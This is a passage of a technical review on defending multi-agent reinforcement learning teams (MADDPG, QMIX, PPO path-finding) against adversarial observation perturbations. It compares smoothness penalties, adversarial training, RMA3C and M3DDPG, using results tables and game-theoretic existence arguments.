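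### Results for a single deterministic actor

The best evidence on deterministic actors comes from single-agent DDPG. Zhang and colleagues trained it 11 times on each of five simulated control tasks and tested each agent under five attacks. The table shows the agent with the median result, first with true observations and then under the attack that hurt it most. Budgets are in standard deviations of each reading:

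| Task | Budget | Ordinary DDPG | DDPG attacked at every training step | Penalty with gradient search | Penalty with upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 → 142 | 1,082 → −52 | 2,186 → 2,007 | 2,254 → 1,820 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 → 606 | 973 → 24 | 3,068 → 1,609 | 3,128 → 1,202 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 → 92 | 1,000 → 82 | 1,000 → 423 | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 → −27.9 | −5.7 → −27.4 | −5.4 → −12.1 | −5.2 → −12.4 |
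| Walker | 0.05 | 1,870 → 790 | 462 → 302 | 3,318 → 1,210 | 4,540 → 1,986 |

The penalty improved results under attack in every task. It also raised the reward without attacks in Ant and Walker, so training for robustness doesn't always reduce performance. Neither way of computing the penalty was consistently better. Results still varied a lot between episodes, especially for Walker, where the standard deviation of the best result under attack was about as large as the result.

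### The penalty on MADDPG teams

Bukharin and colleagues apply the same penalty to teams in a method called ERNIE. They trained MADDPG teams on true observations in four particle tasks, including cooperative navigation and predator-prey, then tested them with increasing observation noise. ERNIE did at least as well as ordinary MADDPG in every setting. M3DDPG, a variant that trains against harmful actions by other agents, was also somewhat robust to the noise.

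This is direct evidence about MADDPG, but it covers only noise. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test these teams under gradient attacks or trained adversaries, which can do much more harm within the same budget. They also report rewards only as curves, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

They do give figures for traffic lights controlled by COMA, an actor-critic method with stochastic policies:

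| Training | True observations | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COMA | −93.97 | −108.05 | −113.24 |
| COMA with ERNIE | −78.39 | −86.37 | −102.45 |

ERNIE scored higher than ordinary COMA in all three columns, but much of its lead was already there without noise. At the highest noise level, ERNIE lost 24 points of reward and COMA lost 19, so a higher score under corruption doesn't necessarily mean that a team is less sensitive to it.

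Bukharin and colleagues also tried a penalty with random Gaussian perturbations, to see whether the search for the worst perturbation is necessary. In the traffic tests, the random penalty worked well against Gaussian noise but poorly when they changed the speed of the cars. That agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training on noise gives image classifiers little protection against attacks.

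Network size may matter too. Actors with 32 or 64 units per layer lost much more performance than those with 128 or 256 when test conditions moved further from training. Lowe and colleagues' actors had 64 units per layer. Bukharin and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network can fit a smooth function closely while staying smooth itself.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retested ERNIE on VDN, a simpler method related to QMIX. Agents trained with the paper's own defence, WALL, won more often than those trained with ERNIE, both with and without attacks.

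### Training on attacked observations

The penalty trains an actor to keep its action the same, even if that action is bad. Adversarial training instead trains the actor to choose a good action when its observation is perturbed. In MADDPG, a designer could replace $\mu_i(o_i)$ in the critic's term with $\mu_i(o_i + \delta_i)$ and still give the critic the true $x$. The update would then move the actor towards the best action for the true situation.

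A memoryless actor can't always learn to act alike on clean and perturbed observations. In the landmark example, the agent should push left when the true distances are 0.60 and 0.45, but right when the true distances are 0.50 and 0.55 and the attacker shows 0.60 and 0.45. The actor receives the same observation in both cases, so it has to compromise between the two actions, and more training won't remove the conflict.

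The perturbations can come from a gradient attack such as the fast gradient sign method, or from a learned adversary. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), designers alternate between training an adversary network and training the team against it. For cooperative navigation, the adversary would have to choose how to change 54 readings at each step.

The policy adversarial actor director method (PA-AD) makes the adversary's task easier by splitting it in two. A learned "director" chooses a harmful action for each agent, and a gradient attack, called the "actor", looks for the perturbation that produces it. Lin and colleagues' attack on QMIX worked similarly, but PA-AD also uses the attack for training. In cooperative navigation, the director would choose three actions, one per agent, instead of 54 changes to the observations. If the agent's own actor is deterministic, the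 gradient attack could minimize the distance between that actor's output and the chosen action.

### Four defences compared on QMIX

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, compared these methods on four StarCraft battles. They attacked all agents at every step, with a budget of 0.2 in three battles and 0.05 in the fourth, and played each test 32 times. These are the win rates, averaged over the four battles:

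| Training | No attack | Fast gradient sign | ATLA adversary | PA-AD adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 99.5% | 1.3% | 61.3% | 0.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 94.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 85.0% |
| Smoothness penalty | 83.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 84.0% |
| ATLA | 85.8% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 3.8% |
| PA-AD | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.5% |

PA-AD gave the best protection overall and lost no battles when there was no attack. Training with the fast gradient sign method protected almost as well and was much simpler.

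ATLA failed almost completely against the other attacks, probably because its adversary was weak. Even ordinary teams won 61% of battles against that adversary. Guo and colleagues had exploding gradients while training it, and their learning rate of only 0.000001 may have left it barely trained. Their result shows that ATLA is hard to train for a team, but not how well it would work with a strong adversary.

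In a battle between two groups of three marines, a team that Guo and colleagues trained with the smoothness penalty won 97% of the time under the fast gradient sign attack but only 34% with true observations. They had also trained the team under that attack, so it may have adapted to perturbed observations at the expense of true ones. Because the training combined the penalty with the attack, the comparison doesn't show what the penalty does by itself.

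The robust teams also trained for 405,000 steps, about twice as long as the ordinary ones, which slightly favors them in the comparison without attacks.

### Keeping the training stable

These methods can further destabilize training that is already unstable. When the actor changes, the worst perturbation changes too, so the next update may undo part of the last one. Bukharin and colleagues found that this made training quite unstable. They proposed a correction that treats the perturbation as a function of the actor's weights, so the gradient also includes a term for how the perturbation would respond to a change in those weights. This term would generally make no difference if the search for the worst perturbation found the exact maximum, but it matters when the search stops after a few steps. In the particle tasks, the corrected version did as well as the simpler one or better.

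The agents can also learn the task before they are trained to be robust. Zhang and colleagues trained DDPG without the penalty for the first million steps, gradually raised the budget over the next half million, and held it at its full value for the last half million.

Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, found that gradually raising the budget with a fixed penalty weight didn't work well for teams whose observations weren't images, so they keep the budget fixed and change the weight. After ordinary training has stabilized, the weight rises from zero to its maximum several times, dropping back to zero between rises. They argue that this lets agents find better behaviour between periods of strong pressure to be consistent.

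RoMFAC is based on mean-field actor-critic, in which each agent responds to the average action of its neighbours, which lets the method handle large teams. Unlike the penalty for MADDPG, RoMFAC's penalty takes the most probable action on the true observation and raises its probability on the worst perturbed one. This makes the policy more certain as well as more consistent. In two simulated tasks, RoMFAC withstood attacks with little or no loss of performance on true observations.

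### Path-finding with a frozen attacker

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (published in May 2026) combines several of these ideas for PPO. Four agents share one network and have to reach their goals on an 8×8 grid. The training loss has three additions:

- **Attacked inputs.** In 30% of the training data, a gradient attack perturbs the observation.
- **Worst-case penalty.** This is the PPO form of the smoothness penalty. It limits how much the action probabilities change under the worst perturbation within a budget of 0.15.
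- **Random penalty.** A cheaper term limits the change under a random perturbation of up to 0.08.

The attacked inputs come from a frozen copy of an ordinary PPO team. When the attacker instead followed the team as it learned, the policy's entropy fell below 0.2 within a few iterations, compared with 1.6 for five equally likely actions. The policy had lost nearly all the randomness that PPO relies on to explore.

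To choose the final network, the study also tests the team under attack every four iterations and keeps the version with the highest success rate. Choosing by success on true observations instead usually picked an early, rather fragile version.

A second recipe continues training from the best result. It adds Gaussian noise to the observation several times and penalizes the policy unless its preferred action wins by a clear margin. These are the percentages of agents that reached their goals:

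| Training | True observations | Average of 21 corrupted settings | Worst setting | Projected gradient descent, budget 0.20 | Same attack, budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Adversarial training and penalties | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Continued training with noise | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

The attacks in the last two columns used five random starts. Both recipes clearly helped, but the gain depended on the test. It was 75 percentage points in the worst setting and 10 points under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.20.

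The 2.5% figure is also puzzling. The paper attributes it to a one-step attack with a budget of 0.20, but a ten-step attack with the same budget should usually be at least as strong, and the same team kept 72.5% success under that. The worst setting may have been a different corruption, such as losing a whole input channel. The average over all settings is therefore a safer guide.

The improvement from continued training may not come from the noise term alone. That stage also had more attacked inputs, a larger bonus for random actions and 50,000 extra steps. Only that stage was repeated with different random seeds, so the variation from the earlier training is unknown.

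### What carries over to MADDPG's actors

MADDPG can use the same kind of penalty as PPO, with the distance between two actions replacing the difference between two sets of probabilities. If MADDPG uses the Gumbel-Softmax for discrete actions, its actors produce probabilities, so the penalties for stochastic policies apply almost unchanged.

A deterministic actor's exploration noise comes from outside the network, so loss of randomness is less of a danger than it was for PPO. However, the actor could learn to ignore its observations. An actor that always gives the same action has a penalty of zero, and a large enough penalty weight λ would make this the easiest solution.

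MADDPG's replay buffer lets designers apply the penalty to observations from many stages of training. However, if the agents always acted on true observations, the buffer may contain few of the situations that an attack leads to. The path-finding results suggest that this gap could matter. When a new network learned to imitate a robust team under noise, instead of practising in the environment, its success with true observations fell to 57.5%. It reached situations that the original team's data didn't cover.

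Smoothing an actor also doesn't teach it how to respond to a misled teammate. That teammate may be far from its usual place, and the resulting change in the actor's observation is real and larger than the budget. Bukharin and colleagues therefore propose an additional penalty on how much the team's estimated value changes when one agent acts differently. In traffic tests, this penalty helped when they changed a random agent's action 3% or 5% of the time. They didn't report testing it on MADDPG.

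### The price of consistency and the choice of budget

A smooth actor can do worse on true observations. In the landmark example, lowering $k$ from 10 to 1 cuts the change caused by the attack from 1.37 to 0.20, but the agent then hardly moves even without an attack.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that good smooth policies exist if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state. Their proof uses a stochastic policy that chooses randomly among actions of similar value. A deterministic actor can't do this, so to change smoothly from pushing left to pushing right, it has to output weak pushes in between. Cooperative navigation also doesn't fully meet the smoothness condition, because the reward drops by 1 as soon as two agents touch.

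A team may get around this by having each agent always cover the same landmark, so that small errors in the distances no longer affect who goes where. The agents sometimes travel further, but they don't have to make a close decision that an attacker could reverse.

The measured loss in performance ranges from none to severe. DDPG with the penalty earned 5% to 7% less reward in Hopper but much more in Walker. The performance of path-finding teams dropped by less than one percentage point, while the QMIX team with the penalty lost most of its battles on one map.

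A larger training budget makes this drawback worse, because the actor has to compromise whenever an attacker within that budget could make the further landmark look nearer. With a budget of 0.1, this is possible only when the landmarks are at similar distances. With Han and colleagues' budget of 1.0, it is almost always possible, so an actor that is consistent over the whole budget could hardly use the landmarks' positions at all.

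If the training budget is small, the actor's action can still change sharply when a perturbation slightly exceeds it. The path-finding teams still had some protection at twice their training budget, and in traffic control Bukharin and colleagues found that every budget they tried was better than none. But those traffic tests changed the cars' speeds and didn't attack the observations.

Designers also have to decide how the budget measures a perturbation's size. ERNIE limits the perturbation's overall length, while the other methods here limit the change to each reading. Moving all 18 readings in cooperative navigation by 0.1 gives a length of 0.42, so an ERNIE budget of 0.1 allows much smaller combined errors than a per-reading limit of 0.1. A single limit also treats all readings alike, although a position sensor may be far less accurate than a velocity sensor. Zhang and colleagues partly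 address this by scaling each reading by its usual variation, but a budget based on each sensor's known errors would match ordinary faults better.

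## Training for the worst case: what can be proved and what RMA3C achieves

A smoothness penalty makes an actor behave alike on similar observations, but it doesn't optimise the actor's reward under attack. To address this, Han and colleagues model attacks on a team as a game, prove what the team can and can't guarantee in it, and train agents for the worst case with an algorithm called robust multi-agent adversarial actor-critic (RMA3C).

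### A game with an adversary for each agent

A state-adversarial Markov game is an ordinary Markov game with one adversary for each agent. At every step, agent $i$'s adversary receives the true state $s$ and picks a state $\tilde{s}_i$ to show the agent from an allowed set $B_i(s)$:

$$\tilde{s}_i \in B_i(s), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_i), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

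Here $s'$ is the next state, which still depends on the true current state. In the particle tasks, the allowed set contains every state within the perturbation budget. The adversaries can show different false states to different agents in the same step, so one agent may see a landmark too far to the left while its teammate sees it too far to the right.

The standard model of a team whose agents have limited views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the environment fixes the probability of each observation, whereas an adversary can choose observations based on the team's policy.

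The two-state game from the comparison with MAPPO illustrates the difference. In that game, agents should match in state 1 and differ in state 2, and the state changes whenever they match. A faulty sensor that always swaps the two states does the agents no harm once they learn to reverse its readings. An adversary that knew they were doing this would stop swapping, and the agents would then get the state wrong.

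### Why the attacker has a best policy and the team may not

A worst adversary exists for any fixed team because the adversaries know the true state, and a finite decision problem with a known state always has a single policy that is best from every state.

The team has no such assurance because it doesn't know the true state. Suppose the attacker always shows state 1 to both agents. They then match with the same probability $m$ in both states, and the values of starting in each one are

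$$V_1 = m(1 + \gamma V_2) + (1-m)\gamma V_1, \qquad V_2 = (1-m)(1 + \gamma V_2) + m\gamma V_1$$

Adding the two equations gives $V_1 + V_2 = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99, whatever the value of $m$. Other attacks may do more harm, so a memoryless policy can guarantee a sum of at most 100.

Always matching guarantees 50.25 from state 1, and always differing guarantees 100 from state 2. A policy that was best from both states would have to guarantee at least that much from each, for a total of at least 150.25, but no such policy exists.

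Agents that ignore their observations can choose any point along this trade-off, and no attack on their observations affects them:

| Probability of matching | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 33.56 | 66.44 |
| 0.1 | 48.08 | 51.92 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50.25 | 49.75 |

Agents that never match earn a reward at every step in state 2, but they never leave state 1. If they match 1% of the time, they leave state 1 after 100 steps on average, but they also sometimes leave state 2.

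Zhang and colleagues had already proved for a single agent that a best memoryless policy need not exist. They suggested that later work redefine "best" or allow policies with memory. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) treats the single-agent problem as a leader–follower game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then responds. This order fits the case of an attacker who studies a team after its training has ended. Even in this game, there is generally no policy that is optimal from every starting state.

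### Averaging over the starting states

Han and colleagues choose another definition of "best". They look for the policy with the highest worst-case value averaged over the starting states:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{s} p_0(s)\, \min_{\chi} V_{\pi,\chi}(s)$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $\chi$ stands for the adversaries' policies. They prove that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. A memoryless policy is then a finite list of probabilities, and its worst-case value changes continuously with them. The set of these lists is closed and bounded, so the worst-case value has a maximum.

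However, a policy with the best average value can still fail completely from some starting states. In the two-state game, the best policy by this definition is to always match if state 1 is the more likely start, and to always differ if state 2 is. Suppose the game starts in state 1 with probability 0.49. Always differing is then worth 51 on average, slightly more than the 50 from choosing at random, but it is worth nothing from state 1. A designer who can't accept that would have to maximize the lowest value instead of the average, which here means choosing at random.

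The same caution applies to mean rewards in cooperative navigation, where starting positions are random. A team with a good mean score under attack may still fail badly from some arrangements of agents and landmarks.

Agents that remember the past can earn more than the best memoryless policy. If the agents in the two-state game know for certain that they start in state 1, they can choose matching actions once and different actions from then on, which earns the full 100 without any further observations. The best memoryless policy earns 50.25 from the same start. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* gives a method for computing approximate equilibria between an agent and an attacker who both remember the past.

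### Whether an equilibrium exists

An equilibrium is a weaker requirement for a team, because it means only that no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. In the two-state game, both agents choosing at random is an equilibrium, because if one agent picks its actions at random, the two match half the time whatever the other does.

Han and colleagues prove that an equilibrium that holds from every state doesn't always exist either. A small change to the two-state game shows why. If agent 1 alone decides whether the pair matches or differs, and agent 2's actions have no effect, an equilibrium would require agent 1's policy to be best from both states, which is impossible.

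He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their robust equilibrium, the adversaries are players too, and neither an agent nor an adversary can gain from any state by changing its policy alone. They prove that one exists if the game meets several conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
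- Rewards are bounded, and the rules of the game don't change over time.
- All agents share one reward.
- In any given state, each of an adversary's actions produces a different false state.

But the changed two-state game meets all these conditions and has no robust equilibrium. Agent 1 can always switch to a policy that ignores its observations, so in an equilibrium it must get at least 50.25 from state 1 and 100 from state 2. Its adversary can always show state 1, which limits the total to 100, so the agent can't get both amounts.

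The gap appears to be that the proof solves a separate small game for each true state. This lets an agent respond to the same false state differently depending on the true state, which it can't observe in the real game. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, and it is safer to claim only that a robust equilibrium exists in some games.

It does exist in the example that He and colleagues use to test their first algorithm, robust multi-agent Q-learning. The rewards are the same as in the game above, but the state changes only after the players earn a reward. In the equilibrium, the players and the adversaries all choose at random, and each state is worth 50 to the players. The algorithm's values settled at 49.99 after about 7,000 steps. In later tests, players with this policy earned stable rewards as attacks became more frequent, while players who relied on their observations earned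 less and less.

This algorithm stores a value for every combination of state, agents' actions and adversaries' actions. The two-player example needs 32 values per player, but with six players it would need 8,192. The algorithm also has to solve a game at every update. He et al. don't expect it to work for very large problems, and they use neural networks instead for the particle tasks.

### How RMA3C trains a team

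RMA3C also uses neural networks. It has actors and a centralised critic, as MADDPG does, and adds an adversary network for each agent. The actors and the adversaries train on the same objective in opposite directions:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V_{\theta,\phi}(s_0)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the actors' weights, $\phi$ is the adversaries' weights and $s_0$ is the starting state. Training repeats these steps:

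1. **Attack.** Each adversary receives the true state and outputs a perturbation within the budget.
2. **Act.** Each actor receives its perturbed observation and chooses an action. The environment responds to the actions from the true state.
3. **Store.** The replay buffer receives the true states, the actions and the rewards.
4. **Update the critic.** The critic learns to estimate the return from the true states and the actions.
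5. **Update the adversaries.** Gradient descent changes their weights to lower the estimated return.
6. **Update the actors.** Gradient ascent changes their weights to raise the estimated return on the perturbed observations.

For a deterministic actor like MADDPG's, the chain rule gives the adversary's gradient as

$$\nabla_{\phi_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\phi_i}\chi_i(s)\; \nabla_{\tilde{o}_i}\mu_i(\tilde{o}_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i\big]$$

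The first factor, how the false observation changes with the adversary's weights, is the only one missing from the critic-based gradient attack. The second is the actor's sensitivity, which a smoothness penalty reduces. If the actor's output hardly changes near the current false observation, the adversary gets almost no guidance on how to improve its attack, even if an observation farther away but still within the budget would do great harm.

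The actors are updated through adversarial training, with an adversary that changes along with the team. The limit for memoryless actors still applies, because several true situations can lead to the same false observation.

### What RMA3C achieved

Han and colleagues tested RMA3C on four particle tasks with a perturbation budget of 1.0. The last two columns here compare its score under the trained adversary with MADDPG's. "Loss avoided" treats the difference between MADDPG's scores with true observations and under the adversary as the full loss:

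| Task | RMA3C, random noise | RMA3C, trained adversary | Gain over MADDPG | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −390.20 | −400.82 | 136.74 | 92% |
| Exchange target | −46.23 | −50.23 | 21.42 | 83% |
| Keep-away | −9.02 | −9.64 | 5.08 | 86% |
| Physical deception | 2.48 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 55% |

RMA3C scored higher than MADDPG in every task under both kinds of perturbation. Its advantage was smaller under random noise, at 97 points in cooperative navigation and 1.24 in physical deception.

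RMA3C's headline improvements of 46.56% under noise and 54.02% under the trained adversary are both over MAPPO in exchange target, where MAPPO did especially badly. Under the trained adversary, RMA3C improved on MADDPG by about 25% in cooperative navigation, 30% in exchange target and 35% in keep-away. Percentage improvements also depend on where the reward scale has its zero, and they mean little in physical deception, where MADDPG's score was negative and RMA3C's was positive.

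The evidence that RMA3C improves on MADDPG is stronger in some tasks than in others. If the ± figures measure the spread between the 10 runs, and RMA3C's scores varied about as much as MADDPG's, the gain under the adversary is about four standard errors in cooperative navigation but only about one in exchange target. The headline figures therefore come from exchange target, the task with the weakest evidence.

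With six agents in cooperative navigation, the reported improvement was only 9.57%. Adding agents means more perturbed observations and more ways for mistakes to combine, but it also makes the task harder to learn, and these effects can't be separated using the scores alone.

### Whether the test was fair

RMA3C's adversary, which was reused on the other algorithms, probably harmed MADDPG less than an optimal adversary for MADDPG's own policy would have, because *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines an optimal adversary as the one that gives a particular policy its lowest value.

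But the test may also have helped RMA3C, because its agents trained against this adversary while it was learning. Once Han and colleagues saved the adversary, it became a fixed rule for turning true states into false ones. Agents can learn to compensate for such a rule, as they can for a sensor that always swaps two states.

The scores give some reason to suspect that the adversary was weak. In cooperative navigation, RMA3C under the adversary scored only 12 points below MADDPG with true observations. If the adversary had used its large budget well, the agents would have had little reliable information about where to go. Its perturbations may have been predictable enough for the agents to work around, or it may never have learned to do as much harm as the budget allowed.

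The other algorithms probably also had a chance to adapt to the adversary during training, but RMA3C may have trained ten times as long, depending on which of the paper's two training lengths is correct.

The best test would be to freeze the trained RMA3C agents and train a new adversary against them, then do the same for MADDPG. If RMA3C's score fell sharply under the new adversary, much of its apparent robustness would have come from adapting to the old one.

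Han and colleagues also give no score for RMA3C with true observations, so it is unclear whether its agents lost any performance in becoming more robust. The agents' score of −390.20 under random noise suggests that any loss in cooperative navigation is not large, unless they do better with noise than without it, as can happen when agents have trained only on perturbed observations.

### A second test of the same idea

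He et al. tested a similar algorithm, robust multi-agent actor-critic (RMAAC), which also trains one adversary for each agent. They compared it with MADDPG and M3DDPG in five particle tasks and a larger version of predator-prey. MADDPG seems to have trained on true observations in this experiment, which therefore more closely resembles an ordinary team whose sensors fail after training.

The adversaries could change observations in two ways. In the "linear" form, an adversary chose what to add to the state. In the Gaussian form, it chose only the average of the noise, and the perturbation varied randomly around it. The agents trained with a limit of 0.5.

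Under RMAAC's own adversaries, its agents scored higher than MADDPG's and M3DDPG's in every task except keep-away with linear perturbations. He and colleagues also tested the teams with Gaussian noise. RMAAC did best in keep-away, predator-prey and the speaker and listener task, and about as well as the others in cooperative navigation.

With true observations, it beat both rivals only in predator-prey. He and colleagues chart these rewards after adding 100 to make them positive, so the size of the gains and losses is hard to judge. The matching RMA3C scores are missing, so we can't tell how much, if at all, RMA3C's training lowers performance when observations are true.

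RMAAC's main test has the same weakness as the RMA3C experiment, because its adversaries had trained with RMAAC's own agents. The Gaussian noise test avoids this problem, but the noise is a milder attack.

In a further test, He and colleagues gave RMAAC's agents several recent observations instead of only the latest one. The mean reward rose in all five tasks, from 5.71 to 7.72 in physical deception but only from −210.41 to −208.19 in cooperative navigation. Memory may help more in physical deception because the other players' movements reveal something about their intentions, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

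### From finite games to neural networks

The existence theorems don't guarantee that RMA3C or RMAAC finds a robust policy. They assume finitely many states and actions, while positions in the particle tasks are continuous. Dividing the map into a fine grid would make the number of positions finite, but there would be an enormous number of states, and the theorems would still guarantee only that a best policy exists, without giving a way to find it.

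The definition of a robust policy also assumes that each policy the team might choose faces the worst adversary for that policy. RMA3C improves the actors and the adversary a little at a time, rather than searching for the worst adversary again after every change to the actors. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this combination of gradient descent and ascent isn't guaranteed to converge.

Training an actor and an adversary at the same time can move them away from the solution. Suppose the return is $x \times y$, where the actor changes $x$ to raise the return and the adversary changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both follow their gradients simultaneously with a learning rate of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per update and is about 145 times the starting distance after 1,000 updates.

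Something similar could happen in the two-state game. While the agents trust their observations, the adversaries learn to swap the states. The agents then learn to assume the states are swapped, the adversaries learn to stop swapping them, and the cycle starts again. If training stops just after the agents have adapted, they score well against the current adversaries, but a new adversary could quickly defeat them.

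Alternating training, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* proposed for single agents, gives the adversary more time to respond before the agent changes again. It doesn't guarantee a worst-case attack either, because the adversary is still a neural network that may stop improving too early. A team's score under any trained adversary is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case return, and the bound is loose when the adversary is weak.

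## Defences that change the critic

MADDPG trains each actor only to maximise its critic's value estimate, and the critic calculates that estimate as if every agent will receive correct observations from the next step onwards. A critic whose estimates allowed for bad cases would lead the actor to choose more cautious actions. Researchers have built several such critics, but most of them allow for problems other than corrupted observations.

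### How M3DDPG works

Agents that train together get used to one another and can do badly when an opponent changes its strategy. To prevent this, Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, developed M3DDPG, which trains each agent as if all the others were about to act against it. It keeps MADDPG's actors and replay buffer but changes the critic's target to

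$$y = r_i + \gamma \min_{a_j',\; j \neq i} Q_i'\big(x', a_1', \dots, \mu_i'(o_i'), \dots, a_N'\big)$$

In the critic's target, agent $i$'s next action still comes from its target actor, but the other agents take the actions that give agent $i$ the lowest value. The critic's later estimates include the same minimum, so the target accounts for bad behaviour by the other agents at every future step. The actor's update also replaces the other agents' stored actions with the worst ones for agent $i$.

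Finding the exact minimum would require a separate search at every update. M3DDPG instead treats the critic as locally linear, an idea it takes from Goodfellow and colleagues' work on image classifiers. It makes a single gradient step away from the actions that the other agents would normally choose:

$$a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j') - \alpha\,\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{a_j} Q_i'\big(x', \mu_1'(o_1'), \dots, \mu_N'(o_N')\big)$$

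Dividing by $\|g_j\|$ gives every perturbation the same length, α. Without the division, the perturbation's length would vary with the size of the critic's gradient, and Shihui Li and colleagues found that this could make training very unstable. In some harder tasks training was unstable even with the division, perhaps because a perturbation of fixed length can overwhelm a small action. They therefore offer a version that also multiplies the perturbation by the size of the action.

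With α = 0, M3DDPG is ordinary MADDPG. With a larger α, the agents train against worse behaviour, but the linear approximation becomes less accurate and the agents may fail to learn the task. The experiments used whichever α worked best out of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

For example, agent 2 might stay at a landmark because agent 1 usually gives way. Suppose agent 1 gives way with a push of 0.8, and agent 2's value rises by 3 for each unit of that push. With α = 0.1, M3DDPG reduces the push to 0.7 and lowers the target for staying by 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29. If agent 2 leaves instead, its value hardly depends on agent 1, so the target for leaving barely changes. This makes staying less attractive relative to leaving. With α = 0.001, the target for staying falls by only about 0.003.

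M3DDPG makes an agent more cautious only when the other agents' behaviour affects the value of some of its actions more than others, because lowering every action's value equally wouldn't change the actor's update.

### Tests against disruptive opponents

Shihui Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG on keep-away, physical deception, predator-prey and covert communication, in which one agent sends another an encoded message while an adversary tries to read it. All four tasks have opponents, so they do not include cooperative navigation, which has none.

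In the first experiment, teams trained with MADDPG and M3DDPG played each other from 2,500 fixed starting positions. In every task, the normal agents scored highest when they had trained with M3DDPG and their adversary with MADDPG. They scored lowest when the methods were swapped.

In a harder test, the researchers froze the trained agents and used DDPG to train a new disruptive adversary from scratch, rewarding it only for lowering the agents' reward. M3DDPG agents kept a higher reward than MADDPG agents in all four tasks. This is stronger evidence than a match against a fixed opponent, because the new adversary could learn to exploit weaknesses in the particular agents it faced.

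A later comparison found a less consistent benefit from M3DDPG. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports how long each side occupied the target in keep-away with one agent and one adversary. Against a MADDPG adversary, an agent trained with M3DDPG occupied it for 16.67 steps per episode and one trained with MADDPG for 16.76, so M3DDPG gave the agent no advantage. It did help the adversary, which occupied the target for 12.09 steps against a MADDPG agent, compared with 9.41 when trained with MADDPG.

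The single gradient step also finds only a nearby bad case. If an agent's value falls slightly when a teammate pushes a little to the left, but collapses when the teammate pushes hard to the right, the step goes left and misses the worse case. Sun, Kim and How (2021) add in *ROMAX* that M3DDPG's performance is very sensitive to the step size. Their method replaces the critic's rectified linear units with looser linear constraints, which turns the search into a linear program and gives a guaranteed lower bound on the critic's estimate for every set of actions within a chosen distance. Because this bound can be very loose early in training, ROMAX trains on a weighted mix of the bound and the ordinary estimate. It outperformed M3DDPG in predator-prey and physical deception, but its guarantee applies to the critic's estimate, which may be wrong.

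### Why this gives little protection against false observations

M3DDPG and ROMAX perturb only the other agents' actions. During training, agent $i$'s own action is always its actor's response to an observation that is assumed to be correct. When agent $i$'s sensors fail, its own action goes wrong, and its critic has not been trained to account for that error.

M3DDPG could still help the teammates of a misled agent, because to them the fault looks like a teammate acting badly, but the size of the mistake matters. The agent between two landmarks changed its push by 1.37 under an attack with a budget of 0.1. With the largest α in the M3DDPG experiments, the perturbation has a length of only 0.1, less than a tenth of that change.

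Han and colleagues included M3DDPG in their tests with corrupted observations. The last column shows how much better it scored than MADDPG under the trained adversary:

| Task | True observations | Random noise | Trained adversary | Gain over MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −390.94 ± 59.83 | −478.96 ± 70.27 | −515.85 ± 74.58 | 21.71 |
| Exchange target | −39.55 ± 20.53 | −54.40 ± 26.64 | −70.68 ± 41.54 | 0.97 |
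| Keep-away | −8.54 ± 5.04 | −11.28 ± 6.71 | −13.51 ± 5.30 | 1.21 |
| Physical deception | 2.12 ± 1.04 | 1.30 ± 0.58 | −0.70 ± 0.96 | 0.25 |

In cooperative navigation, M3DDPG was about 2% better than MADDPG under random noise and 4% better under the adversary. RMA3C's gain under the same adversary was more than six times as large. If the ± figures measure the spread between the 10 runs, M3DDPG's gain is less than one standard error in every task. If they measure the spread between episodes, the gain in cooperative navigation is probably real, though small.

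In exchange target, M3DDPG was 6.24 points ahead of MADDPG with true observations and 0.97 ahead under attack, so the attack lowered M3DDPG's score more than MADDPG's. Like MADDPG's scores, M3DDPG's don't show how a team would cope if its sensors failed only after training, because the agents appear to have trained on perturbed observations.

### Uncertain rewards and dynamics

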